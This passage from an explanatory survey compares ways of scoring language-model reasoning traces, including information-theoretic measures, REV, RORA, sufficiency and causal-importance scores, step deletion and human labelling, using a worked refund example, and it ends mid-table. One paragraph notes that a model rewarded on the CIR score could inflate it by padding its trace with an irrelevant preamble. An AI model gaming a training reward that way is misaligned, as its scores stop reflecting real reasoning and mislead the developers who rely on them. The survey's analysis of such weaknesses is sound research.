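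For each student, the researchers ranked the 11 teachers' datasets by each metric and by the student's later performance, then correlated the two rankings. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave an overall grade after assessing accuracy, rigor, completeness, efficiency and presentation.

| Metric | Average correlation | Range across the students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.33 | 0.10–0.54 |
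| Average surprisal | 0.49 | 0.24–0.70 |
| LLM judge's grade | 0.52 | 0.40–0.61 |
| Length in tokens | 0.53 | 0.45–0.68 |
| Keyword score | 0.65 | 0.55–0.75 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

Counting six words and measuring length did better than a language model that read the traces, but the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 could easily be chance. Each student's correlation is computed over only 11 datasets, so by the usual approximation, a value of 0.53 for one student is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.85. All five students learned from the same 11 sets of traces, so averaging their results helps less than averaging five independent experiments would. The table also gives absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a high or a low score was the better sign.

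Three teachers account for much of the success of the simpler metrics. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote traces averaging about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens, while every other teacher averaged at least 8,800. They also had the lowest keyword scores and produced the three worst results for four of the five students, so any metric that separates them from the rest will appear to predict student results well. For the other eight teachers, the published figures give average correlations of roughly −0.2 for length, 0.1 for the judge's grade, 0.2 for the keyword score and 0.7 for the rank-surprisal ratio. Eight teachers are too few for precise figures, but length and keyword scores seem to reflect differences between model families more than differences in reasoning quality.

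The rank-surprisal ratio holds up much better, although its inventors chose its formula and its limit on ranks, and they report how other choices performed on the same results. A limit of 500 gives an average correlation of 0.82, while a limit of 50 or no limit gives 0.70. Subtracting surprisal from rank instead of dividing gives 0.59. A metric chosen from several candidates will usually look somewhat better than it would on new data. However, they kept the simpler formula even though a small change to the exponent on surprisal would have raised the correlation to 0.87.

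### Choosing one trace at a time

Correlations between whole datasets don't show whether a metric can choose between traces for the same problem. For each of the 5,000 problems, Yang and colleagues had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and used each metric to select one. They then trained the students on the selected traces. These are the students' average test scores:

| Selected trace | Qwen3-14B | Average of the five students |
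|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 44.0 |
| Longest | 71.4 | 44.5 |
| Lowest average surprisal | 73.4 | 45.1 |
| Highest keyword score | 72.3 | 47.8 |
| Highest grade from the LLM judge | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 51.3 |

Selecting traces by the judge's grades beat random selection for all five students and was slightly better on average than selecting by the keyword score, even though the grades had a lower correlation in the earlier test. Selecting the longest trace was almost useless and made three students slightly worse than random selection did. A developer who looked only at the correlations might have chosen length over the judge.

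The rank-surprisal ratio was the best rule for every student. Part of its advantage came from finding a good teacher, since 67% of the traces it selected for Qwen3-14B came from one model, QwQ-32B. Training on that teacher's traces alone gave a score of 77.4, so choosing individual traces added about one point. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which teacher to use, and the ratio can help find one with little computation. Scoring 5,000 traces took one processor-hour, compared with 12 for the LLM judge. Students trained on the selected traces also did better on science questions, averaging 40.4%, compared with 36.6% for the judge's selection and 35.3% for a random one.

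### Useful to a student, useful to a reader

The qualities that make a trace good for teaching can be irrelevant to someone who has to act on it. Among the traces that the ratio selected for one student, about 19% of the checkable answers were wrong. Discarding wrong traces before selection, wherever a correct one was available, did not improve the students' average, which went from 51.3 to 50.7. A student may learn how to set out a problem or try another approach from a trace that ends in a mistake, but a clerk who followed a refund trace with a wrong answer would pay the wrong customers.

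The ratio also depends on which words the student tends to predict. In the refund trace, the effects of the words "divorce" and "limit" on the ratio would each depend on how likely the student was to write that word at that point. Rewriting the trace with the student's second-choice words could improve the ratio without changing any fact or inference. The ratio doesn't measure whether the clerk needed to know about the divorce.

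The same is true of length, keyword counts and average surprisal. ROSCOE's redundancy score comes closer, but only when someone has already written a solution without the unneeded step. Another metric, CAID, is meant to identify low-utility steps from the trace itself. A developer who wants to find out whether the 30-day limit matters more than the divorce has to test which steps are necessary for reaching the decision.

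## Measuring whether reasoning contains the information an answer needs

A step contributes to a decision if reading it reduces someone's uncertainty about what the decision should be. Information theory measures that uncertainty as entropy:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y),$$

where $Y$ is the decision and $p(y)$ is the probability of each outcome. A decision that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a trace $T$ and the decision is the average drop in entropy from reading the trace:

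$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T),$$

where $H(Y \mid T)$ is the entropy that remains afterwards.

Suppose a refund case $X$ consists of two independent facts, each true half the time. $A$ is whether the request is late, and $B$ is whether the customer is divorced. The shop refuses late requests and grants all others, so $Y = A$. A trace can state either fact, both or neither:

| Trace | Bits about the decision, $I(T;Y)$ | Bits about the case, $I(X;T)$ |
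|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A, B$ | 1 | 2 |

The last two traces are equally informative about the decision, but the one with both facts carries one more bit about the case, which the decision doesn't need.

### Sufficient and minimal traces

A trace is sufficient if it carries all the information about the decision that the case contains, so that $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$. A trace derived only from the case can't carry more, because of the data processing inequality, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains. A sufficient trace is also minimal if no other sufficient trace carries less information about the case. The trace "$A$" is minimal, and "$A, B$" exceeds the minimum by 1 bit.

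*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) uses essentially this definition for latent thoughts, the internal representations that some models use instead of written reasoning. In its example, the input includes a literary sentence that is irrelevant to the output, so a minimal representation has to discard it. A written trace that met the same requirement would leave out the divorce.

Few real cases divide so neatly into needed and unneeded facts, and most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient summary. Tishby and colleagues therefore proposed a trade-off in *The information bottleneck method*, which looks for the trace that minimizes

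$$I(X;T) - \mu\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalizes information about the case, and $\mu$ sets the weight on each bit about the decision. With $\mu = 2$, the trace "$A$" scores $1 - 2 = -1$, the lowest and therefore best of the four. The trace "$A, B$" scores 0, the same as an empty trace, because the unneeded bit adds 1 to the score. If $\mu$ is below 1, the empty trace scores best, because even the needed bit adds more to the score than it subtracts.

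Researchers can check minimality directly when they know which quantities an answer depends on. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) does this with computer-generated school mathematics problems. In the standard setting, only 0.4% of the traces for correctly answered problems defined an unneeded quantity. When the text of each problem stayed the same but the question was about a different, randomly chosen quantity, the share rose to 3.7%. In a second setting, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities in the traces were ones the original question would have required, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of those available. The model had apparently learned which quantities such problems usually ask for, so its traces looked minimal until the question changed.

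### Why more text never lowers sufficiency

Suppose a model adds some text $S$ to a trace $T$. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(T, S; Y) = I(T;Y) + I(S; Y \mid T).$$

The last term is the information that $S$ adds for someone who has already read $T$. It can't be negative, because an ideal reader can always ignore $S$. If a trace already states whether the request is late, mentioning the divorce, the customer's address or even her whole message adds exactly 0 bits. A score that measures only sufficiency therefore can't penalize unneeded information, and a trace that copies out the entire case gets the maximum score.

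Other properties that researchers pair with sufficiency don't fill this gap. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require three things of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: $H(Y \mid T)$ is low, so the trace settles the answer.
- Completeness: $I(X; Y \mid T)$ is close to 0, so the question adds almost nothing once the reader has the trace.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the model's answer.

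The traces "$A$" and "$A, B$" both meet the first two conditions perfectly. If the model relies on what it wrote about lateness, both also meet the third. Necessity here applies to the whole trace, so a trace can pass even if most of its sentences are unnecessary.

These properties are also hard to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four LLM judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3% of the time. Qwen3-8B also ranked higher on the entropy measure of sufficiency and on measures based on how sensitive the answer was to each part of the input. But a measure of necessity that compared the model's answers with and without the reasoning trace wrongly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher.

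### When the question already settles the answer

The model that writes a trace has read the question, as have many of the people who check the trace. For them, the relevant quantity is $I(T;Y \mid X)$, the information the trace adds about the answer beyond what the question gives. In the refund example, the order date, the request date and the shop's policy already determine the decision. When the question determines the answer, $H(Y \mid X) = 0$, so no trace can reduce the uncertainty. "That is 45 days" and the mention of the divorce both add 0 bits. This is because Shannon's measure describes a reader who has already worked out every consequence of the question and so doesn't need the reasoning.

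This causes trouble for the information bottleneck as well. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, point out that the standard version treats the trace as the only route from the question to the answer. A language model can look back at the question while it writes the answer, so the standard version may encourage it to repeat material it already has. They replace the second term to give a conditional bottleneck:

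$$I(X;T) - \mu\, I(T;Y \mid X).$$

When the answer can be computed from the question, the new term is 0 for an ideal reader whatever the trace contains, so the best trace would be empty. The formula is useful only with a reader that can't work out the answer from the question alone, so Massoli and colleagues estimate the term from whether a real model gets the answer right. They use this estimate as part of a training reward.

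### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built this kind of reader into the definition of information. Their example is encrypted messages that reveal an opponent's plans. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost worthless to anyone else.

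Their measure, $\mathcal{V}$-information, starts with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprisal of the correct answer under the best rule in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

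The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

For example, a clerk might be able to compare two numbers but not count the days between two dates. If half of all requests are late, a clerk who has only the dates and the 30-day limit must guess whether a request is late, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Including "That is 45 days" in the trace removes that uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of usable information to this clerk. It provides none to a colleague who can count the days, and mentioning the divorce provides none to either of them.

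The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, because computation can create it, for example by decrypting a message or writing out a subtraction. The way a text presents a fact also affects how usable the fact is. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a reader limited to linear predictions. An input can contain the full answer and still be of little use to this reader because the relationship between the input and the answer is nonlinear.

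Another advantage of $\mathcal{V}$-information is that researchers can estimate it by training a model to predict the answer and measuring its errors. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of these estimates. If the set of rules isn't too complex, the bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

However, usable information doesn't solve the problem of padding. Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If the reader can also ignore any part of the input, adding an unneeded detail such as the divorce can't lower the score. A real model can't always ignore such details. When Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant statements into traces, their judges rejected many more correct answers. A score computed with a real model might therefore fall when a trace contains unneeded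 information, but how far it falls would depend on how easily that model gets distracted.

### REV and the vacuous explanation

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) turned usable information into a score for written explanations. Earlier metrics checked whether a model predicted the answer more accurately with the explanation than without it, so an explanation could pass by repeating the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator". The explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" states the answer but gives no reason for it.

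REV uses a sentence of this kind as its baseline. For an explanation $r$, an answer $y$ and a baseline sentence $b$ that joins the question and the answer,

$$\text{REV} = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

Here $g$ is a language model trained to predict the answer from the explanation and the baseline together, and $g'$ is one trained to predict it from the baseline alone. If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, using natural logarithms. A score of 0 means the explanation adds nothing to the baseline, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

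REV gave baseline sentences low scores on a set of five-option commonsense questions, while two accuracy-based metrics scored them highly. Chen and colleagues also had people rate four kinds of explanation for 230 of these questions. Of the three metrics, only REV ranked the four kinds in the same order as people did.

REV measures how much an explanation supports its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Of two early large models, LaMDA had a higher average score for its explanations than GPT-3 (0.99 versus 0.92), although LaMDA answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

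A high REV score also doesn't mean that an explanation contains the right amount of information. Chen and colleagues tested REV on 250 explanations that people had labeled as containing "Not Enough", "Enough" or "Too Much" information. They converted these labels to 0, 1 and 2, so explanations with too much information received the highest number. This is reasonable for checking whether REV tracks the amount of information, but REV can't indicate when an explanation contains more than the reader needs.

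### How RORA corrects for a restated answer

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that REV still rewards restated answers when the question has only two possible answers. They used true-or-false questions that require several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The best explanations listed the relevant facts, for example that people can ride horses. Others just stated the answer, as in "The answer is True". Each score below is an average over the test questions:

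| Explanation | REV | RORA | RORA without its correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts and the stated answer | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| Stated answer only | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.673 |

REV's baseline causes the problem. The baseline sentence "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already reveals that the answer is "true", so relevant facts can remove little further uncertainty. "The answer is True" can remove the rest because a model can interpret it even more easily. REV would give a score of 0.147 if the baseline left the correct answer at a probability of about 0.86 and this statement raised it to almost 1. Repeating the question also scored well, at 0.436, because REV's models are not given the question.

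The problem depends on the kind of question. On the five-option questions, Jiang and colleagues found that REV correctly scored relevant facts (0.284) above a stated answer (−0.010). But a refund decision has only two outcomes, so it resembles the questions on which REV fails.

RORA uses the question as its baseline and trains the reader to ignore words that give the answer away. Jiang and colleagues first train a very simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and mark the words that most influence its predictions. This model is too simple to follow an argument, so it relies on giveaways such as "True". A second model then rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. For a question whose answer is "true", the training data now contains both "The answer is True" and "The answer is False". The researchers then train the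 reader on all the versions and penalize it for relying on anything that predicts the answer in one version but not in another.

The score is the improvement that the explanation $r$ gives this reader over a model that sees only the question $x$:

$$\text{RORA} = \log p_{\text{reader}}(y \mid x, r) - \log p_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x).$$

Without the correction, a stated answer scores 0.673, close to the maximum of $\log 2 = 0.693$ for a question whose two answers are equally likely. With the correction, it scores 0.038, and adding the stated answer to the relevant facts barely changes their score. RORA's scores have a modest correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings of individual explanations, compared with 0.05 for REV.

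RORA would sensibly give little credit for the words "so refuse" in the refund trace. But if the divorce doesn't help predict the decision, a well-trained reader won't use it, so mentioning it doesn't change the score. The human raters couldn't have exposed this weakness either, because Jiang and colleagues asked them how much an explanation added to the question and answer, and the highest option was "Sufficient Additional Info".

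### Sufficiency of Reasoning

Newer metrics apply these ideas to the traces that models write before they answer. Yu and colleagues call the score from their sufficiency test Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A second model, the verifier, reads $t'$, the trace without its stated answer, once with the question $q$ and once alone:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t')\},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's answer. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. In Jia and colleagues' terms this tests completeness, since it checks whether the question adds anything to the trace.

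An ideal verifier's answers don't depend on unneeded sentences, so adding one to $t'$ changes neither $\hat{y}(q, t')$ nor $\hat{y}(t')$, and SR stays the same. The refund trace, for example, scores 1 with or without the mention of the divorce. An unneeded sentence might change a real verifier's answers, but it might change both to the same wrong answer, which the formula counts as a success.

Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because a trace can score well even when some necessary steps are missing. The choice of verifier made little difference in their tests. Scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97, though both are small models from the same company.

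They also worried that a model trained on SR could score well by copying the question into its trace, so they designed a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. This would remove the divorce from the refund trace, but also the dates and the 30-day limit, since those come from the question too. The verifier would be left with only "That is 45 days" and "45 exceeds 30", which might not be enough to infer that the shop should refuse. The stricter version could therefore fail a trace for stating facts that a reader without the question needs.

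### Causal Importance of Reasoning

The second score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), measures how much the model's own answer depends on its trace. Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token and record $p_k$, the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading the question and the first $k$ tokens. They compare this with $p_n$, the probability after all $n$ tokens, and take the average:

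$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{JS}(p_k, p_n).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution covers two outcomes, the final answer and anything else. The divergence is 0 when $p_k = p_n$ and grows as the difference between them increases. A CIR near 0 means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything, which was common after training on outcome rewards.

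Unneeded text can move this score in either direction. Let $D$ be the sum of the divergences, so that CIR is $D/n$, and suppose that the model adds $m$ tokens that don't affect its answer. If they come last, the probability has already reached its final value, so each new token contributes 0 to the sum:

$$\text{CIR}_{\text{last}} = \frac{D}{n + m}.$$

This is always lower than $D/n$ unless CIR was already 0. If the tokens come first, the model spends them in its initial state of uncertainty. Each one contributes $d_0$, the divergence between the model's probability before it has read any of the trace and its final probability:

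$$\text{CIR}_{\text{first}} = \frac{D + m\,d_0}{n + m}.$$

This is higher than $D/n$ whenever $d_0$ exceeds the average divergence over the original trace. $d_0$ usually does if the trace gradually leads the model to its answer, because the model starts furthest from its final state.

For example, suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.5 until the third token of a four-token trace raises it to 1. The first two divergences are 0.311 bits each and the last two are 0, so CIR is 0.156. Adding four irrelevant tokens at the end reduces CIR to 0.078, while adding them at the beginning raises it to 0.233. If a developer used CIR as a reward, the model could raise its score by writing a long preamble about the customer's circumstances.

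Both scores also tended to be higher for longer traces. With the smallest model that Yu and colleagues trained, length correlated at 0.70 with CIR and 0.59 with SR. These correlations don't prove that padding raised either score, because some of the shortest traces were worthless. On one type of puzzle, another model's trace had shrunk to the placeholder "reasoning process here".

Neither score identifies which part of a trace is unneeded. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) instead searches for the shortest set of steps that still leads the model to the correct answer. Another approach is to measure the effect of each step as the model reaches it.

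### Information gain per step

*Think or Not?* (2025) measures how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer. After step $i$, the model gives each candidate answer a probability, and $H_i$ is the entropy of those probabilities. The step's information gain is

$$\Delta I_i = H_{i-1} - H_i.$$

If the model is unsure whether to refuse the refund, the step that applies the limit should have a large gain, and the step that mentions the divorce should have a gain of about 0. Of these measures, this one comes closest to identifying the unneeded step.

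But a necessary step can also have a gain of 0. Suppose the answer depends on whether two random bits match. Learning the first bit leaves the answer equally uncertain, and learning the second settles it. The second step gets all the gain, although both were necessary. The dates in the refund case are similar, because the order date helps little until the request date appears. On a set of true-or-false logic problems, *Think or Not?* found that entropy rose and then fell, so the early steps had negative gains.

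The model may also favor an answer before it starts to reason. *Think or Not?* found that this was often true of questions the model went on to answer correctly, especially ones that tested knowledge. A confident model has little uncertainty to lose, so every step has a small gain, even steps that a person would need. The method does help to decide when a model can stop reasoning. Stopping QwQ-32B once entropy was low enough cut its token use by 50.8% over six benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose slightly. QwQ-32B therefore didn't need about half of the text, although a person checking its work might have wanted some of it.

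There is a deeper problem, which is that entropy measures how certain the model is and not whether it is right. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, separate the two by also measuring the gain toward the true answer $y^*$:

$$\Delta^*_k = \log \frac{p(y^* \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_k)}{p(y^* \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1})},$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th step. They then give an example in which entropy always falls while the expected gain is negative. A question has two possible answers, and the model initially gives each a probability of 0.5. It then writes one of two steps, chosen at random. One raises the probability of the true answer to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. In both cases the model becomes more certain, and its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 in natural units. But the expected gain toward the true answer is

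$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.36 \approx -0.51.$$

The model has settled on an answer at random. The information gain is real because the step helps predict which answer the model will give, but the step doesn't indicate which answer is correct. Something similar would happen in the refund case if the model was undecided and the mention of the divorce led it to make an exception that the policy doesn't allow. The step would have a high information gain because it moved the model firmly towards the wrong decision.

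How often this happens depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues followed 16 models through their traces and correlated the entropy of the answer with the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the models tended to become more certain and more correct together. These are some of the results:

| Model | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics |
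|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, before instruction training | −0.297 | −0.617 |
| Gemma-2-9B, after instruction training | 0.641 | 0.509 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training | −0.315 | −0.393 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after instruction training | 0.755 | 0.487 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B, trained to reason | 0.795 | −0.775 |

Instruction tuning made falling entropy a much better sign of progress. The reasoning model had the highest correlation in this table on easy problems and the lowest on hard ones. Part of that reversal may come from the experiment's design, which limited outputs to 600 tokens and counted a missing answer as a possible answer. Entropy could therefore have fallen because a model that reasons at length became steadily more certain to run out of tokens before answering. Even so, a developer can't assume that a step with high information gain brought the model closer to the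 correct answer, and checking this requires knowing that answer.

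## How researchers decide that a step is unneeded

Researchers have to know which steps are unneeded before they can show that a score misses them. The divorce in the refund trace looks like an easy case, but long traces also contain restatements, second attempts and checks, which are harder to classify. To identify unneeded steps, researchers have stopped traces early, deleted or rewritten steps, mapped how steps depend on each other, and asked people to label them. These methods give widely different results, even for the same model.

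### Stopping a trace early

The simplest test is to interrupt the model. For a trace with $N$ steps, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* keeps the first $k$ steps, inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning and asks for the final answer. The critical point $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ at which the model answers correctly, and the redundancy ratio is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

For the algebra trace that reached its answer in the first of 86 steps, the ratio is $1 - 1/86$, or 98.8%.

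The experiment covered 1,880 correct traces by four reasoning models on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. The average ratio ranged from 61% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the competition problems, to 93% for QwQ-32B on school arithmetic. The median critical point was the first step in six of the eight combinations of model and problem set. Redundancy fell as problems got harder, but was between 46% and 85% even at the highest difficulty level. These figures are approximate, since DeepSeek-R1's ratio on the competition problems is 69% in the main results but about 76% in a check on how the traces were split into steps.

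The paper separates informational redundancy from computational redundancy. A step is informationally redundant if the model no longer needs it to give the correct answer, and computationally redundant if generating it served no purpose. The ratio measures only informational redundancy. The test needs the correct answer to find the critical point, but the model has to decide when to stop without it. A simple rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 once two consecutive steps ended on the same number cut its words by 68%, but its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

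Early stopping has other weaknesses. It never tests the model with no trace, so a critical point of 1 could mean either that the first step contained the solution or that the model didn't need to reason. It also counts lucky guesses, which are rare in competition mathematics but common when there are only two possible answers. A model that guessed independently after each step of the refund trace would have an 87.5% chance of being right at least once by step 3.

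The method also removes steps only from the end, so everything before the critical point counts as needed. If the divorce had come first in the refund trace, early stopping could not have identified it as redundant.

### Deleting steps

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, look for unneeded steps anywhere in the trace. They define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A ten-step trace has 1,024 possible subsets, so they delete steps one at a time instead of testing every subset. In each round, they try removing each remaining step, then delete the one that does the least harm without changing the answer. They stop when any further deletion would change the answer.

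They applied this to four models on six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. On average, the procedure removed 46% of the steps and preserved the answer 86% of the time. It is puzzling that this wasn't 100%, since the procedure accepts only deletions that preserve the answer. Perhaps the models answered differently when asked again. Randomly deleting 40% of the steps preserved 57% of answers, compared with 84% for the deletion procedure.

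The share of removable steps also depends on what the researcher wants to preserve. When removing steps had to keep the probabilities of the possible answers close to their original values, and not just keep the same top answer, the share fell to as little as 34%. It was 51% when the units were sentences and 33% when they were paragraphs.

Chowdhury and Manocha also measure how much each step matters on its own:

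$$\Delta_t = \ell(\text{trace without step } t) - \ell(\text{full trace}),$$

where $\ell$ is typically the surprisal of the model's original answer. A large $\Delta_t$ means that the answer becomes much less likely without the step. They set negative values to zero and calculate each step's share of the total. The three most important steps held 65% of this measured necessity on average. The traces averaged 9.9 steps, so three steps would have held about 30% if all steps mattered equally.

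A trace can have more than one minimal core, and the procedure may not find any of them. Suppose a clerk sees only the refund trace, with "so refuse" deleted from step 6. "That is 45 days" and "The limit is 30 days" are enough for the clerk to decide. But the procedure could delete "That is 45 days" early on, because the two dates make it unnecessary. It would then be left with the two dates and the limit, and couldn't delete any of them, although a smaller set would have been enough.

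Both sets include the limit and leave out the divorce. But the models in the experiment could still see the question, which in the refund case contains the dates and the policy. The core for these models could therefore be just the words "so refuse", or it could be empty.

When Chowdhury and Manocha gave the cores to other models, those models reached the original answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% when given full traces and 64% when given random selections of the same length. This suggests that the cores contain real support for the answer, although a step that simply states the answer would work just as well.

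### Replacing steps

Deletion leaves a gap in the text, and a model may respond to the gap as well as to the missing information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead replace a step and have a model write the rest of the trace again. They adapt definitions from the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that using the trace $S$ would turn a wrong answer into the correct answer $y$:

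$$\text{PS} = P\big(A_{do(S)} = y \mid A \neq y, \bar{S}, q\big).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $A$ is the model's answer, and $\bar{S}$ is the (possibly empty) reasoning that originally produced the wrong answer. The notation $do(S)$ means that the researcher sets the reasoning trace to $S$ instead of letting the model generate it.

The probability of necessity starts from a trace that gave the correct answer. It is the chance that the answer would become wrong if step $t$ were different:

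$$\text{PN} = P\big(A_{do(S')} \neq y \mid A = y, S, q\big),$$

where $S'$ keeps the steps before $t$, replaces step $t$ and rewrites everything after it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency combines the two conditions:

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(A_{do(S)} = y,\; A_{do(S')} \neq y\big).$$

If the original trace always leads to the correct answer, this is simply the chance that the rewritten trace fails. To estimate it, the researchers generate $k$ rewritten traces and have a validation model $V$ score each one:

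$$\text{PNS} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V(S'_j).$$

If ten rewritten traces score 0.9 on average, the step has a PNS of 0.1, and the method drops it if the threshold is above 0.1. The rewritten steps must differ in meaning from the originals. Otherwise, the model could restore the missing step in other words.

In one test on school arithmetic, pruning reduced the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.3 and raised accuracy from 90.0% to 95.8%. On problems from a US mathematics competition, the same version of the method shortened the average trace only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The procedure uses the correct answer to decide which traces to prune, so the accuracy gains may not carry over to new problems. Training small models on 1,229 pruned traces provides better evidence. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, solved 91.7% of a set of mathematics problems in an average of 36 steps, compared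 with 82.8% in 52 steps after training on unpruned traces.

The validation model judges coherence and logic as well as the answer, so the estimate has the same weaknesses as LLM judges. Replacement also tests whether the model could have taken another route, which doesn't show whether a reader needs the original one. In the refund case, the model could write that the last day for a refund was 31 March and that the request came later. That route skips steps 3, 4 and 6, so all three could get a low score, but without them the clerk would see the two dates and not the limit.

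### Finding the shortest path

A trace often goes back to correct or repeat itself, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, represent this as a graph. GPT-5 splits the trace into steps, labels what each one does and finds the steps that state an answer. The program links each step to the next and adds shortcuts around corrected mistakes, abandoned attempts and checks. It then lists the paths from the start to a correct answer, shortest first, and GPT-5 decides whether the answer follows from the steps on each path alone. The first path to pass is the shortest effective path. With $|V|$ steps in the trace and $L$ on this path, the redundancy ratio is

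$$R = \frac{|V| - L}{|V|}.$$

Across 21 models and 896 questions, average redundancy ranged from 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 86.5% for Qwen3-Max. Differences in what counted as a step may explain some of this range. Gemini 3 Pro averaged nearly 390 tokens per step and DeepSeek-R1 about 29, so Gemini's steps may have been much larger, or the graph may have covered only a summary of its reasoning.

The method is fairly stable. Its results agreed 94.2% of the time over three runs on development data from three models. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 rewrite the shortest paths as smooth text, with the final answer hidden, and gave them back to the original models. The models kept their original level of accuracy 95.1% of the time, but having written the traces themselves, they may not have needed much help.

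The graph is less useful for a trace that runs straight from start to finish. The refund trace contains no corrections, repetitions or checks, so it has no shortcuts, and its only path includes the step about the divorce. The program would leave that step out only if GPT-5 labeled it as irrelevant. The result would then depend on an LLM judge's opinion of a single sentence, and the graph would add nothing.

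### Asking people

People can judge whether a step contributes something without running a model. For *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) recruited 21 graduate students to assess how six models reasoned about 100 Python programming tasks, with three students assessing each trace. The students marked a step as essential if it introduced necessary information, performed a required calculation or made a crucial connection, and as non-essential if it was redundant or didn't advance the solution.

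On average, the students considered 80% to 97% of a model's steps essential. The share is high partly because Xue and colleagues had told the models to organize their reasoning into numbered steps, so the students weren't reading raw traces. The responses averaged only 6.3 steps, and a model that writes such a short list has probably already left out most of the repetition.

The students' scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.926, where 1 is perfect agreement. But each score is the share of a trace's steps that a student labeled essential, so scores can match even when students disagree about which steps are essential. If one student rejects only the second of four steps and another rejects only the fourth, both give the trace 75%, although they disagree about two steps.

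The labels also depend on how people treat restatements. A worked example for the study counts a step about understanding the requirements as essential, but the study's list of common faults includes repeating information from the problem description. Three steps of the refund trace restate the order date, the request date and the 30-day limit, all of which the model was given. People could disagree about whether these steps are necessary or repetitive.

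The researchers also asked the models to redo successful tasks in fewer steps. On ordinary tasks, cuts of 10% to 30% often preserved success, but on hard tasks they rarely did. There were only 14 hard tasks, and no model had originally solved more than five of them. In one failure, cutting the reasoning from seven steps to four removed the parts about reading the input file and saving the result.

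Several of these studies include DeepSeek-R1, which makes it possible to compare the methods on one model:

| Method | Source | Type of problem | Steps the method calls unneeded |
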